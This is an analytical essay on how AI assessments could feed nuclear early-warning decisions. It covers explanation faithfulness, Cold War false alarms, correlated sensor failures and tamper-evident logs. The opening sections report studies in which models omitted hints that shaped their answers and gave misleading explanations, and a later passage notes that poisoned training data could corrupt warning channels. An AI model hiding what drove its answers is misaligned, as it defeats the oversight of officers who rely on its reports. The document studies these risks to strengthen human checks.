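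Part of the improvement comes from the test, since Young used more explicit hints and even DeepSeek-R1 scored higher this time, at 74.8 per cent. The score also depended on the kind of hint. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9 per cent of those that gave a Stanford professor's opinion. The second kind is more like what a military program would be given, such as a note in the file recording what a senior commander already believes.

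The 53.9 per cent figure came from another AI model, which judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A second scoring method, which mostly searched for keywords and so counted almost any mention, gave 97.3 per cent for the same hints. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in close to half the cases their reasoning did not show that his opinion had decided the answer. An officer who read such reasoning would learn that the opinion was present but could easily miss its influence.

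The officer might not see the reasoning at all. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages, but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers shown to the user. For one OpenAI model the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the models may have left out the hint simply because the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Either way, the final answers contained much less of the information the officer would need. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which studies the same gap, points out that such filtering makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring a model.

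Much of a long chain of thought may have no effect on the model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which models kept writing out arguments long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to reflect how a model reached its answer when the model couldn't have got the answer right without it. A chain of thought is therefore probably better evidence of how a model did a hard calculation, such as working out which of several flight paths fits the radar data, than of how it made a judgement it could have made at once.

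The strongest evidence in favour of asking the program comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that tests with planted hints become less informative as models improve and stop falling for them. Their alternative is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. They measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

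gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts the model's answers correctly 80 per cent of the time without its explanations and 86 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with other AI models as the observers. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them about matters such as whether a patient has heart disease. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation also helped observers more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack.

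An officer could use this kind of knowledge to judge whether a program that rates an attack as likely would still do so if the 14 launchers turned out to be decoys. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four women and swerving into four men, or the same with the sexes exchanged. It chose to go straight when that meant killing the men, giving as its reason a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when going straight meant killing the women.

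About 7 per cent of the larger models' explanations were highly misleading. At that rate, if the failures were independent, a staff that relied on 20 explanations during a crisis would have a 77 per cent chance of receiving at least one that was highly misleading. The cases were yes-or-no questions based on a short list of facts, so they do not show how well a model could explain a judgement drawn from thousands of intelligence reports. Developers have since released stronger models, and their explanations may be better.

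Better training might also help models report what influenced their answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found that models trained on worked examples struggled to state the factors behind a decision, even when they had correctly identified those factors and were asked to explain. The researchers instead reward a model for mentioning the factors that changed its answer and leaving out those that did not. This requires tests to establish which factors mattered, and such tests would be harder to construct for a judgment about an enemy's intentions than for an exam question.

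### Whether explanations help people judge

Even a faithful explanation would be of little use if it did not help the officer tell good advice from bad. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation, in some cases a highly persuasive one. The explanations changed how often people relied on the AI, but did not make their decisions more accurate or their confidence better matched to their accuracy. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and this difference was clearest among those who saw the prediction alone. This last result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming, but it does not support the idea that an AI's explanations protect people against its mistakes.

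Explanations also take time. People who received the most persuasive ones took much longer to respond, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. A 300-word explanation takes about 75 seconds to read at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute. That is a quarter of the five minutes left for questions in the earlier example of a 15-minute warning, not counting time spent checking whether the explanation is true.

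An officer in that position might do better with the figure and one short statement of what evidence would change it. The officer could check that statement against the sensor data, whereas a persuasive paragraph mostly gives them more of the machine's assessment.

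## What can be checked in the minutes available

Several times during the Cold War, warning crews had to check machine-generated warnings against sensor data, and declassified records show roughly how long the checks took. None of the machines used machine learning, but the crews' problem was close to the one an officer with an AI-assisted warning would face. A screen showed an attack, and they had minutes to decide whether to believe it.

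The military had plenty of practice at assessing possible attacks. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 conference calls about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, about one every four days. Only four led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The military had never convened the final kind, which includes the president.

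### November 1979: test data on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) is the White House covering memo for the explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. Brown reported that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and that the duty staff could not immediately tell the attack was false.

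The attack on the displays looked real because it was a simulation designed to look real. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD had scheduled a test of new warning software, using a simulated world war on an off-line backup system. The simulation somehow reached the live displays. Nobody had loaded a training tape by mistake, though press reports blamed a staff member for doing so and that account is still repeated. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion.

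The officers knew none of this at the time. They could check the sensors, though, because some satellite and radar data reached the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, without going through NORAD's computers. In less than a minute, officers at both places noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no missiles.

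Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared until NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The two figures may refer to different moments. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him.

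Finding out what had gone wrong took much longer. Within two weeks Brown could tell Carter that test data had entered the system, but not exactly how. After four months of tests at NORAD, its commander, General Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

### June 1980: a failed chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, less than two minutes after the first alarm. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data was ambiguous.

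The screens cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 intercontinental missiles, and later 220, all of which had supposedly landed already. People in the Pentagon could easily doubt this because the building was still standing.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post decided within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Brown added that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's totals, so the duty officers could see from the start that nothing supported the totals.

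The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The duty officer at the Pentagon had called it partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. It also set off routine precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. Nobody had much reason to hurry the conference, since they did not believe there was an attack. Still, an organisation can keep acting on a warning long after an officer is convinced it is false.

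Nobody on the call knew why the numbers had appeared. NORAD could not have told them, because its own screens received data by another route and it could not see what it was sending to everyone else. To test the lines, its computers constantly transmitted a message that normally gave the number of attacking missiles as zero. A faulty component was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The same fault had falsely shown SAC 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May, and NORAD had begun to investigate. On 6 June, NORAD reproduced the error by running the system in the same configuration, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Engineers eventually blamed a 46-cent chip, but Brown had to tell Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

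A well-known story about 1979 probably describes this night instead. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, the former defence secretary Robert Gates writes that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning the president when his assistant, William Odom, called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates dates this to November 1979, but that month's alarm began shortly before nine in the morning, and both the hour and the numbers fit June 1980 better. According to a later Archive posting, Odom also wrote that he had monitored the June call, which he found "eerie".

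### September 1983: Petrov's alarm

Stanislav Petrov had less information. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at the bunker that monitored the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he remembered a siren and a red screen with the word "launch" on it. The system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". It then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike".

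Petrov knew a fair amount about how the computer reached its result. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer reported it, and he doubted that one could have passed them all in those circumstances. He said the strength and clarity of the alert made him suspicious. He could also ask a second group of specialists watching the American missile forces, who told him they had registered no missiles. RFE/RL adds that ground radars had not confirmed the launches even minutes later.

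Petrov was under orders to base his decision on the computer's readings and to treat the other specialists as a support service. He telephoned army headquarters anyway and reported a malfunction. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* says he had ten minutes to decide and that the system had already sent the alerts to the General Staff automatically. If so, he was telling his superiors how to interpret an alarm they already had. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. Thirty years later he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, so his evidence was much weaker than that of the American crews, who could see that their sensors were working and detecting nothing.

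Petrov could not have found the cause of the false alarm from his desk. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite.

A few days later Petrov received an official reprimand, not for his decision, he said, but for mistakes in the logbook. He had not filled in the journal during the alarm. It is hard to blame him, but his reasons and their order now rest on interviews he gave years afterwards. In 1999 he told the Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", as Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) recounts. He also said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and he stressed the 28 or 29 checks to the BBC. All of this may be true. But people are often wrong about what moved them, as Nisbett and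 Wilson's experiments suggest, and an entry made at the time might have shown whether he made up his mind before or after the other specialists reported. (An automatic log would not have needed him to write anything.)

### Looking outside the system

In all three cases, people rejected the warning using information that had not come through the faulty part of the system. They didn't need to know the cause, and nobody found it until the danger had passed. An officer could probably reject some false warnings from an AI this way, without learning that an AI was involved.

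After the June alarms, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made this habit a rule. They told commands not to raise their forces' readiness unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a 1980 command history published by the National Security Archive. Petrov's orders, by contrast, gave the computer's reading priority over the observations of people looking for missiles by other means.

Some of the doubts, however, came from the warning itself, because the numbers were jumbled in 1980 and the alert was suspiciously perfect in 1983. A coherent false warning, like the simulated attack of 1979, gives fewer such clues.

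A second sensor also could not have dismissed the alarm of 15 March 1980, because the missiles were real. Soviet forces launched four of them from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise, and the early flight path of one suggested that it might land in the United States. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive records that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Checking the equipment could not have settled this sooner, because officers needed to see more of the flight.

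These alarms also came in peacetime, when the sensors were intact. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have done something more dangerous if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. In a war, an enemy might attack the satellites and radars first, and a blank radar screen would be much less reassuring. Hart and Goldwater worried about the opposite mistake. They noticed an "air of confusion" after the crews rejected the June data, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

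### Lin's argument about 1979

Brown's account complicates Lin's claim that an AI would have taken the realistic test data of November 1979 for a real attack. The data reached NORAD's warning display, but the satellites' and radars' own channels stayed blank. An AI that read only what NORAD's computers had processed would have mistaken the test for an attack, as Lin says. If it had also read the direct channels, it would have had access to the same contradiction that the officers noticed within a minute, and it might have flagged it in a second. Lin's argument is therefore strongest when false data enters at the sensors, because the direct channels would then be wrong too.

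The argument can also fail if the AI has outside context. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a test on 6 March 1980 in which an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data as real, much as in November. This time, NORAD had told all the users about the test 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights in the command centre and opened a voice line between the sites. Everyone concerned recognised the error at once. An AI with the test schedule and a connection to the warning lights could have identified the error too.

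But such context would probably not have helped in November 1979. Brown responded by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned in advance, which suggests that no such warning had been given. If so, an AI that checked the test schedule would have found no test and might have become more confident that the attack was real. In a crisis, much of the outside context would also point towards war. And if an AI learned to discount alarms during exercises, an enemy who knew the schedule could attack during one.

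Lin's underlying worry is that AI could give leaders false confidence, and the design of the display affects this as much as the program does. In June 1980, the officers saw false totals next to blank sensor readings. A display that merged the two into one confidence score, like the display the Pentagon asked companies for in September 2026, would hide that contrast unless it also showed the direct readings.

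### A time budget for a modern warning

Suppose a warning of a missile launch arrives with an AI-generated confidence score of 92 per cent. The earlier illustration allowed five minutes to assess a warning and five to send and carry out an order. That leaves ten minutes between alarm and decision, including the assessment, if the missiles land after 15 minutes, and 25 if they land after 30. The times in the table are illustrative guesses, with comparisons from the Cold War cases where they exist.

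| Check | Illustrative time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Look at satellite and radar readings that bypass the AI | 1 minute | Under a minute in November 1979 |
| Ask another command post what its screens show | 1 minute | SAC telephoned NORAD early in the alarm of 3 June 1980 |
| Ask whether a test or software change is under way | 1 minute | Immediate on 6 March 1980, after 72 hours' notice |
| Ask the sensors' crews whether their equipment is working | 2 minutes | None |
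| Find out which program produced the score, and from what data | 2 minutes, if the display can show it | None |
| Run the program again without one of its inputs | 5 minutes | None |
| Have analysts judge the raw data without the program | 15 minutes | None |
| Find the fault | Days or longer | Nine days from first appearance to reproduction in 1980; unexplained after four months in the 1979 case |

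An officer working through the list alone would finish the first four checks in five minutes and know which program was involved after seven. A 15-minute warning leaves 10 minutes for both the checks and the decision, so the president would have three minutes to hear the options and decide. Running the program again would bring the total to 12 minutes, which is too long for a 15-minute warning. A 30-minute warning leaves 25 minutes, so the president would then have 13. Adding the analysts' separate judgement would bring the total to 27 minutes, too long even for a 30-minute warning, but a second team could finish it in time by starting when the alarm sounded.

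If five people did the first five checks at once, they would need only two minutes, but they would be using the same telephone lines to reach the same few busy people. The time estimates are also probably optimistic, since the conference of November 1979 took nearly six minutes to reach its conclusion, with no AI to ask about. If every check took twice as long, one officer would need 14 minutes for the first five, which is too long for the 15-minute case.

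A sensible officer would check the direct readings first, because they might show that there are no missiles, in which case the AI's role would not affect the decision. The score matters most when the direct readings are ambiguous, for example when a satellite has detected a heat source and the program has classified it as a missile. The officer would then need the later checks, which show what the AI contributed, but those take too long.

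The list would be much less useful for a claim about an enemy's intentions, which no sensor can confirm.

### Using AI to do the checking

AI could also make the checks faster. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that AI can find patterns in sensor data faster than people can, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. She also warns that operators may lack the time or information to challenge AI's mistakes. Agahi points out that technical failures caused several past false alarms, and thinks AI could help spot faulty sensors.

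The first four checks are mostly comparisons and status reports, which suit a computer well. A program could compare every missile on the display with the direct readings all day and have the result ready when an alarm sounded. If that cut the four checks from five minutes to one, the officer in the 15-minute case would gain four minutes, more than the three left for the president.

Some checks do not need AI. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, describes two that NORAD added after the 1980 alarms. Ordinary software traced each message through its preparation to make sure that what went out matched what had come in, and a display showed NORAD what it was sending to the other command posts. Either measure would probably have exposed the faulty chip within seconds.

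Machine learning can add more where no simple comparison works, such as in telling a rocket plume from a reflection. Petrov's alarm would still have been a hard case, because Forden thinks it may have been the first time the sun, satellite and missile fields had lined up that way since the system began operating the year before. If so, a program trained on the satellites' own data would have had no example to learn from, though it might still have warned that the viewing conditions were unusual.

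AI could also speed up the search for a cause, because it can read computer code and equipment records far faster than NORAD's engineers could in 1980, but it could not make a chip fail again on demand.

An automatic check can itself fail, as one did in 1980. After the alarm of 3 June, NORAD changed its software to recognise the same error if it happened again. The error returned three days later, and the new software did not immediately identify it, but people did. NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the displays.

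A good filter would also change how crews interpret an alarm. If AI had removed nine in ten of the 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted, crews would have held about 15 conferences in 18 months. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one, so a system with fewer of them could be safer. But crews would also have had much less practice at doubting their screens, and more reason to believe the alarms that remained.

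A checking program is more useful if it reports something the officer can confirm on another screen in seconds, such as "All radars working, no tracks." If it reports only a 90 per cent chance that the alarm is false, while the warning program reports a 92 per cent chance that it is real, the officer has to reconcile two scores with less time than before.

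## When agreement between sources proves little

If one program rates an alarm as probably real and another rates it as probably false, an officer who sees both ratings knows that one is wrong. The officer has no such reason for doubt when two sources agree, and American warning procedure treats agreement as strong evidence. That evidence is weaker the more often the two sources would be wrong together.

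### Why the United States wants two kinds of sensor

The American practice, called dual phenomenology, requires that two sensors measuring different physical effects both detect a missile. An infrared satellite detects the heat of the rocket motor, and a ground radar detects echoes from the missile itself. Sunlight on high clouds, which fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983, can look like a hot motor but gives a radar nothing to track. Electronic interference may confuse a radar without producing any heat. When both sensors indicate a missile, a real missile is usually the most likely explanation.

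*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Peter Hayes, 2026) examines the missile warning rules that STRATCOM issued in 2011 and may since have replaced. Operators can adjust how readily a sensor reports a launch, but according to the instruction the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". A second kind of sensor is meant to catch the false reports that remain.

Accounts differ on when the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues describe it as a condition for raising an alert, while Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe it as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. Hays suggests that the main infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. These differences may partly reflect timing. Satellites detect a launch before radars can detect the missile, so satellite data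 could start the process and radar data could arrive while it is under way.

The second sensor is not always available. STRATCOM's instruction rates infrared or radar coverage as green if it includes at least 75 per cent of the area a threat could come from. Two systems that each cover exactly 75 per cent might overlap on only half of that area, so both could be rated green when only one can detect a particular launch. Cruise missiles and bombers are also much harder to confirm by satellite because, as Richter and Tom point out, they give off far less heat than ballistic missiles.

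Two satellites are a weaker check than a satellite and a radar. For regional missile warning, the instruction requires two infrared satellites to view an area from different angles before the area can be rated green. The second angle helps locate a missile and might have exposed the 1983 reflection. But both satellites detect heat, and the same ground station may process their data.

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

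Suppose two channels, each made up of a sensor and the software that interprets it, have to classify the same unexplained events. Each gives a false alarm for one event in 1,000. If their false alarms are independent, both will be wrong about the same event one time in 1,000,000 (1,000 × 1,000).

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several apparently separate sources wrong at once. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with a number called beta (β), the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause common to both:

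chance that both are wrong = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Here p is each channel's false-alarm rate. The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers coincidences between unrelated false alarms. If a tenth of each channel's false alarms have a shared cause, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00000081. Both channels then give a false alarm about once in 10,000 occasions, a hundred times as often as if they were independent. Coincidence accounts for less than 1 per cent of those cases.

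The formula assumes that both channels have the same false-alarm rate, that a shared cause always sets off both, and that their other false alarms are independent. If a shared cause set off the second channel only half the time, the first term would halve. In a crisis, beta could rise because an enemy might try to deceive both sensors at once.

A second alarm should persuade an officer much less if false alarms can have a shared cause. In the earlier case, the chance of an attack was one in 10,000 beforehand, and one alarm raised it to about 9 per cent. Assuming both channels always detect a real attack, a second, independent alarm raises it to 99 per cent. If a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, the same two alarms raise it to only about 50 per cent, though the officer's screen could look the same in both cases.

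AI could make each channel more accurate while making agreement between them weaker evidence. Suppose two channels each give a false alarm once in 1,000 occasions, for unrelated reasons, so both are wrong together about once in a million. New software cuts each channel's rate to one in 10,000, but a tenth of the remaining false alarms now have a cause that affects both channels. Both would then be wrong together about once in 100,000 occasions, ten times as often as before. Anyone who tested the channels separately would find a tenfold improvement and miss the increase in shared false alarms.

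### How AI can link the channels

The simplest link between the two sensors is a single trained model that a contractor has adapted for both. Two separately built models can also share training data. Developers need labelled examples to teach a radar program which tracks were missiles, and they might take the labels from satellite records. The radar program could then learn the satellites' mistakes. Developers might also train both models on the same simulated attacks, with the same assumptions about what an attack looks like.

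An adversary could deliberately cause two sources to make the same error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that poisoned training data or tampered code could distort the analysis of early-warning data, and that the damage could spread unnoticed because large models are opaque. If both channels were trained on the same data, an adversary could compromise both by corrupting that data once.

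A fusion program, which combines readings from several sensors, can make one channel's output depend on another's even when the channels share no model or training data. Suppose that, starting from even odds, the satellite's data alone implies a 90 per cent chance of a missile and the radar's data alone implies 50 per cent. A program that uses the satellite's report to interpret the radar return might show 90 per cent for the radar too. An officer who took these for two independent findings would conclude that the chance was nearly 99 per cent, but the evidence supports only 90 per cent because the radar data added nothing.

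Using satellite data to aim a radar is reasonable, but it becomes a problem if the radar software also lowers its threshold for identifying a missile there. Lin suggests that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster, which would be useful if it found the reason for the conflict. But a program that hides the conflict without explaining it removes the kind of clue that helped crews reject past false alarms.

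Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working when a sensor fails, and detect a missile sooner. Richter and Tom see dual phenomenology as deliberately giving up some of these gains to get a separate second identification. They think China may be choosing differently. Chinese military researchers have published designs that use machine learning to combine several sensors' measurements into one assessment, and a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found more concern about missed detections than about false alarms. Richter and Tom would take a separate algorithm for each type of sensor as a sign that China keeps its confirmations separate, but they have found few such signs. The evidence is indirect, since journal articles may not match what China has built, and they acknowledge that high confidence isn't possible.

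### Several reports from one source

Circular reporting is an older version of this problem, in which information from one source reaches intelligence analysts by several routes and seems to come from several sources. Suppose an intercepted message suggests that an adversary's missile crews are leaving their barracks. Three offices each ask a chatbot for an assessment, and each chatbot finds either the intercept or another office's summary of it. The three reports differ in wording and emphasis, and they may no longer show where the claim came from.

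If the intercept is four times as likely to appear before an attack as otherwise, it should raise an officer's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to 50. An officer who counts the three reports as independent evidence of that strength would reach 94 per cent. More reports would push the estimate higher, and AI can produce them very easily.

The warning network already has defences against simple repetition. It sends the same sensor message over both a fast link and a slower, more survivable one, so software at the receiving end deletes the duplicate. Hayes also describes what the instruction calls a double release, in which a station reports one missile under two track numbers and must cancel one of them at once. These defences work because the network can detect two copies of a message or two tracks of one missile. Three paraphrases of an intercept would probably get past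 a filter that looks for copies. A language model could help spot that they make the same claim, but showing that they had one origin would require knowing which documents each chatbot had used.

In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing a release button twice, before sending a regional missile warning. This guards against accidental presses, but an operator who wrongly believes a missile is in flight will still press the button twice. In a crisis the site commander may drop the second action.

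### What an operator would have to know

To tell real agreement from apparent agreement, the officer would need to know whether the two findings came from different sensors, whether the programs that produced them shared a model or training data, and whether either program had received the other's output. For written reports, the officer would need the original observation on which each was based.

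A display could show much of this by giving each sensor's finding before fusion and adding a line such as "Infrared and radar findings use the same classifier". Staff would have to identify the shared parts beforehand, because a 15-minute warning would leave no time to do so. STRATCOM's instruction already makes one office responsible for strictly controlling the warning system's architecture, partly through boards that control its configuration. Those boards could keep a list of shared parts and update it whenever a contractor retrained a model.

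The line would warn the officer but would not show how far to trust the alarms. In the earlier example, after two alarms from channels with a shared classifier, the chance of attack could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if the second alarm merely repeated the first, to 99 per cent, if the shared classifier had no bearing on this event. An officer would be right to treat the two alarms as little better than one until something else confirmed them.

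No display can list a shared cause that nobody has discovered, and ruling one out from a good record would take a long time. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit on a failure rate at three divided by the number of trials without a failure, so engineers would need 30,000 occasions without a joint false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 10,000. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift at the satellite warning base in Colorado. Even if the models faced 20 suitable occasions a day, reaching 30,000 would take about four years. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000,000 would take about 400 years, and retraining either model could make the old record irrelevant. Engineers could learn more by feeding both models the same strange events and counting how often they failed together.

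### Keeping one channel free of machine learning

Another approach is to prevent this kind of link. WIRED reported in 2025 that Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, thought AI should not count as one of the two confirmations. In its narrow form, this is hard to dispute, because a program that analyzes satellite data and reports a likely attack is only interpreting an existing observation. A more demanding version would keep machine learning out of one whole channel, from the sensor to the officer.

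That channel would need automation. According to Hays, early missile-warning radars already relied on automatic filtering because the job was too difficult for unaided people, and by the 1970s American satellites recognised rocket plumes automatically. Some experts count even rule-based programs as AI, so banning everything anyone calls AI would leave no usable channel.

A workable rule would allow fixed, inspectable code and exclude trained models. This would suit nuclear planners. According to Mishra and Reiner, they have historically favoured systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. The rule would also have to stop trained models from influencing the channel indirectly, for example by adjusting its thresholds or deciding which readings to discard as faulty. The officer would have to see the channel's result before the fused one. Even then, the two channels could share a communications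 line or power supply, as they could before anyone used machine learning.

A radar channel with fixed rules could be much less accurate than one with machine learning and still be worth having. Suppose the fixed-rule channel gives a false alarm once in 200 occasions and the machine-learning channel once in 1,000. If the fixed-rule channel is paired with an independent satellite channel that also errs once in 1,000, both will give a false alarm together once in 200,000 occasions. Two AI channels that share a tenth of their false alarms would do so once in 10,000. The fixed-rule channel would have to be wrong one time in ten before its pair was as unreliable as the two AI channels, though crews would probably start ignoring it well before its error rate got that high.

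Missed attacks are the greater drawback. If a fixed-rule channel that missed 5 per cent of real attacks had to agree with another channel that missed 1 per cent, about 6 per cent of attacks would go unconfirmed, assuming independent misses. With an AI channel that missed 1 per cent in place of the fixed-rule one, the figure would be about 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and outsiders cannot easily replace them with real ones, because the released instruction blacks out the ten measures STRATCOM uses to judge regional warning. A government that planned to launch before the missiles landed would find the extra misses much harder to accept than one prepared to ride out an attack. The gap between the two channels would probably also be wider for decoys or unfamiliar missiles, for which nobody had written good rules.

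Parts of the idea have fairly broad support. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, wants decision-makers always to be able to check AI against independent sources, and wants warning systems to keep working if the AI fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of an expert workshop, recommends marking off human controls from machine-derived inputs as the United States modernises NC3. Workshop participants also worried that people would lose skills they no longer used, so crews would need to use the AI-free channel routinely, not only in emergencies.

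The doubts come mainly from people who expect AI to improve confirmation itself. Saltini and colleagues assume that AI-driven fusion will reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also suggests a compromise in which several algorithms are trained on different data. That would remove one shared source of error and keep more of AI's accuracy, but the algorithms could still have the same design flaw or be built on the same mistaken assumption about how an attack would begin. For a decision to launch, the fixed-rule channel looks like the better second confirmation wherever it can detect the threat reasonably well, and AI can still help with everything else.

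A command could use AI to cast doubt on a reported attack but not to confirm one. An article in War on the Rocks considers an algorithm that could give leaders compelling evidence that a nuclear alert was false. An enemy might then try to make the program classify a real attack as a false alarm, so officers would need to check those findings too. If the program usually flagged false alarms, they would also have to avoid treating an unflagged alarm as confirmed.

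## What logs can show during a crisis and afterwards

An officer can find out whether two alarms passed through the same model only if there is a record of which model handled each one. Most other questions about AI's part in an assessment also depend on records. Software can make many of these records automatically. Investigators could use them after a crisis, and officers might be able to use some during it.

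### What to record

The assessment gave a 65 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, partly because a model had counted 14 launchers outside their garrison. The table lists what a useful log of the work behind it would contain.

| Item | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The satellite picture and the time the satellite took it | Soundness |
| Model version | The version retrained in March | Presence, and soundness if that version has a test record |
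| Request | An instruction to count launchers outside the garrison | Place |
| Output | 14 launchers | Place |
| Items the program dropped | Three vehicles it judged to be trucks | Influence, where the AI left something out |
| Later edits | At 09:20 an analyst changes 14 to 12 | Place |
| Who opened the result, and when | The watch officer, at 09:31 | Influence |
| The officer's estimate before opening it | 20 per cent, at 09:29 | Influence |

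The model version matters because test results go out of date. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Those figures are of little use for judging a model that a contractor has since retrained. If the log named the version, staff could look up the right test results, and they could check the picture itself for cloud.

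If the logs recorded the inputs, version and request, investigators could also rerun the program with one thing changed. They would need a copy of the old model, which somebody would have to keep after it was replaced.

It is easier to rule out influence from the logged times than to prove it. If the officer raised the alert level at 09:28 and first opened the assessment at 09:31, the assessment did not cause the decision, unless a colleague had already read it out over the telephone. If the officer opened the assessment first, it may or may not have affected the decision. To calculate the weight of advice, investigators would need the officer's estimate from before they read the assessment. This is the only item in the table that software cannot collect unaided, because someone has to type it in.

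Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators of military AI should examine the people, the command structure and the pace of work along with the model. A log can record some of this. If it showed that an analyst approved 200 machine counts in an hour, investigators would know that each count got 18 seconds on average, which they couldn't learn from the word "approved" alone.

### Making later changes detectable

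After a disaster, some people named in a log would have reasons to alter it. A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes, though it does not prevent them. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a fixed-length number called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. For the hash functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest as the first.

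Each entry in the log includes the digest of the entry before it:

digest of entry n = H(content of entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

Suppose entry 1 in a log records the model's count of 14. Entry 2 records the analyst's correction to 12 and the digest of entry 1, computed with a hash function. Entry 3 records that the officer opened the assessment and includes the digest of entry 2. If someone deletes entry 2 to hide the correction, entry 3 will still contain entry 2's digest, which will no longer match any entry in the log. To cover up the deletion, they would have to rewrite entry 3, which would change its digest, and then rewrite every later entry.

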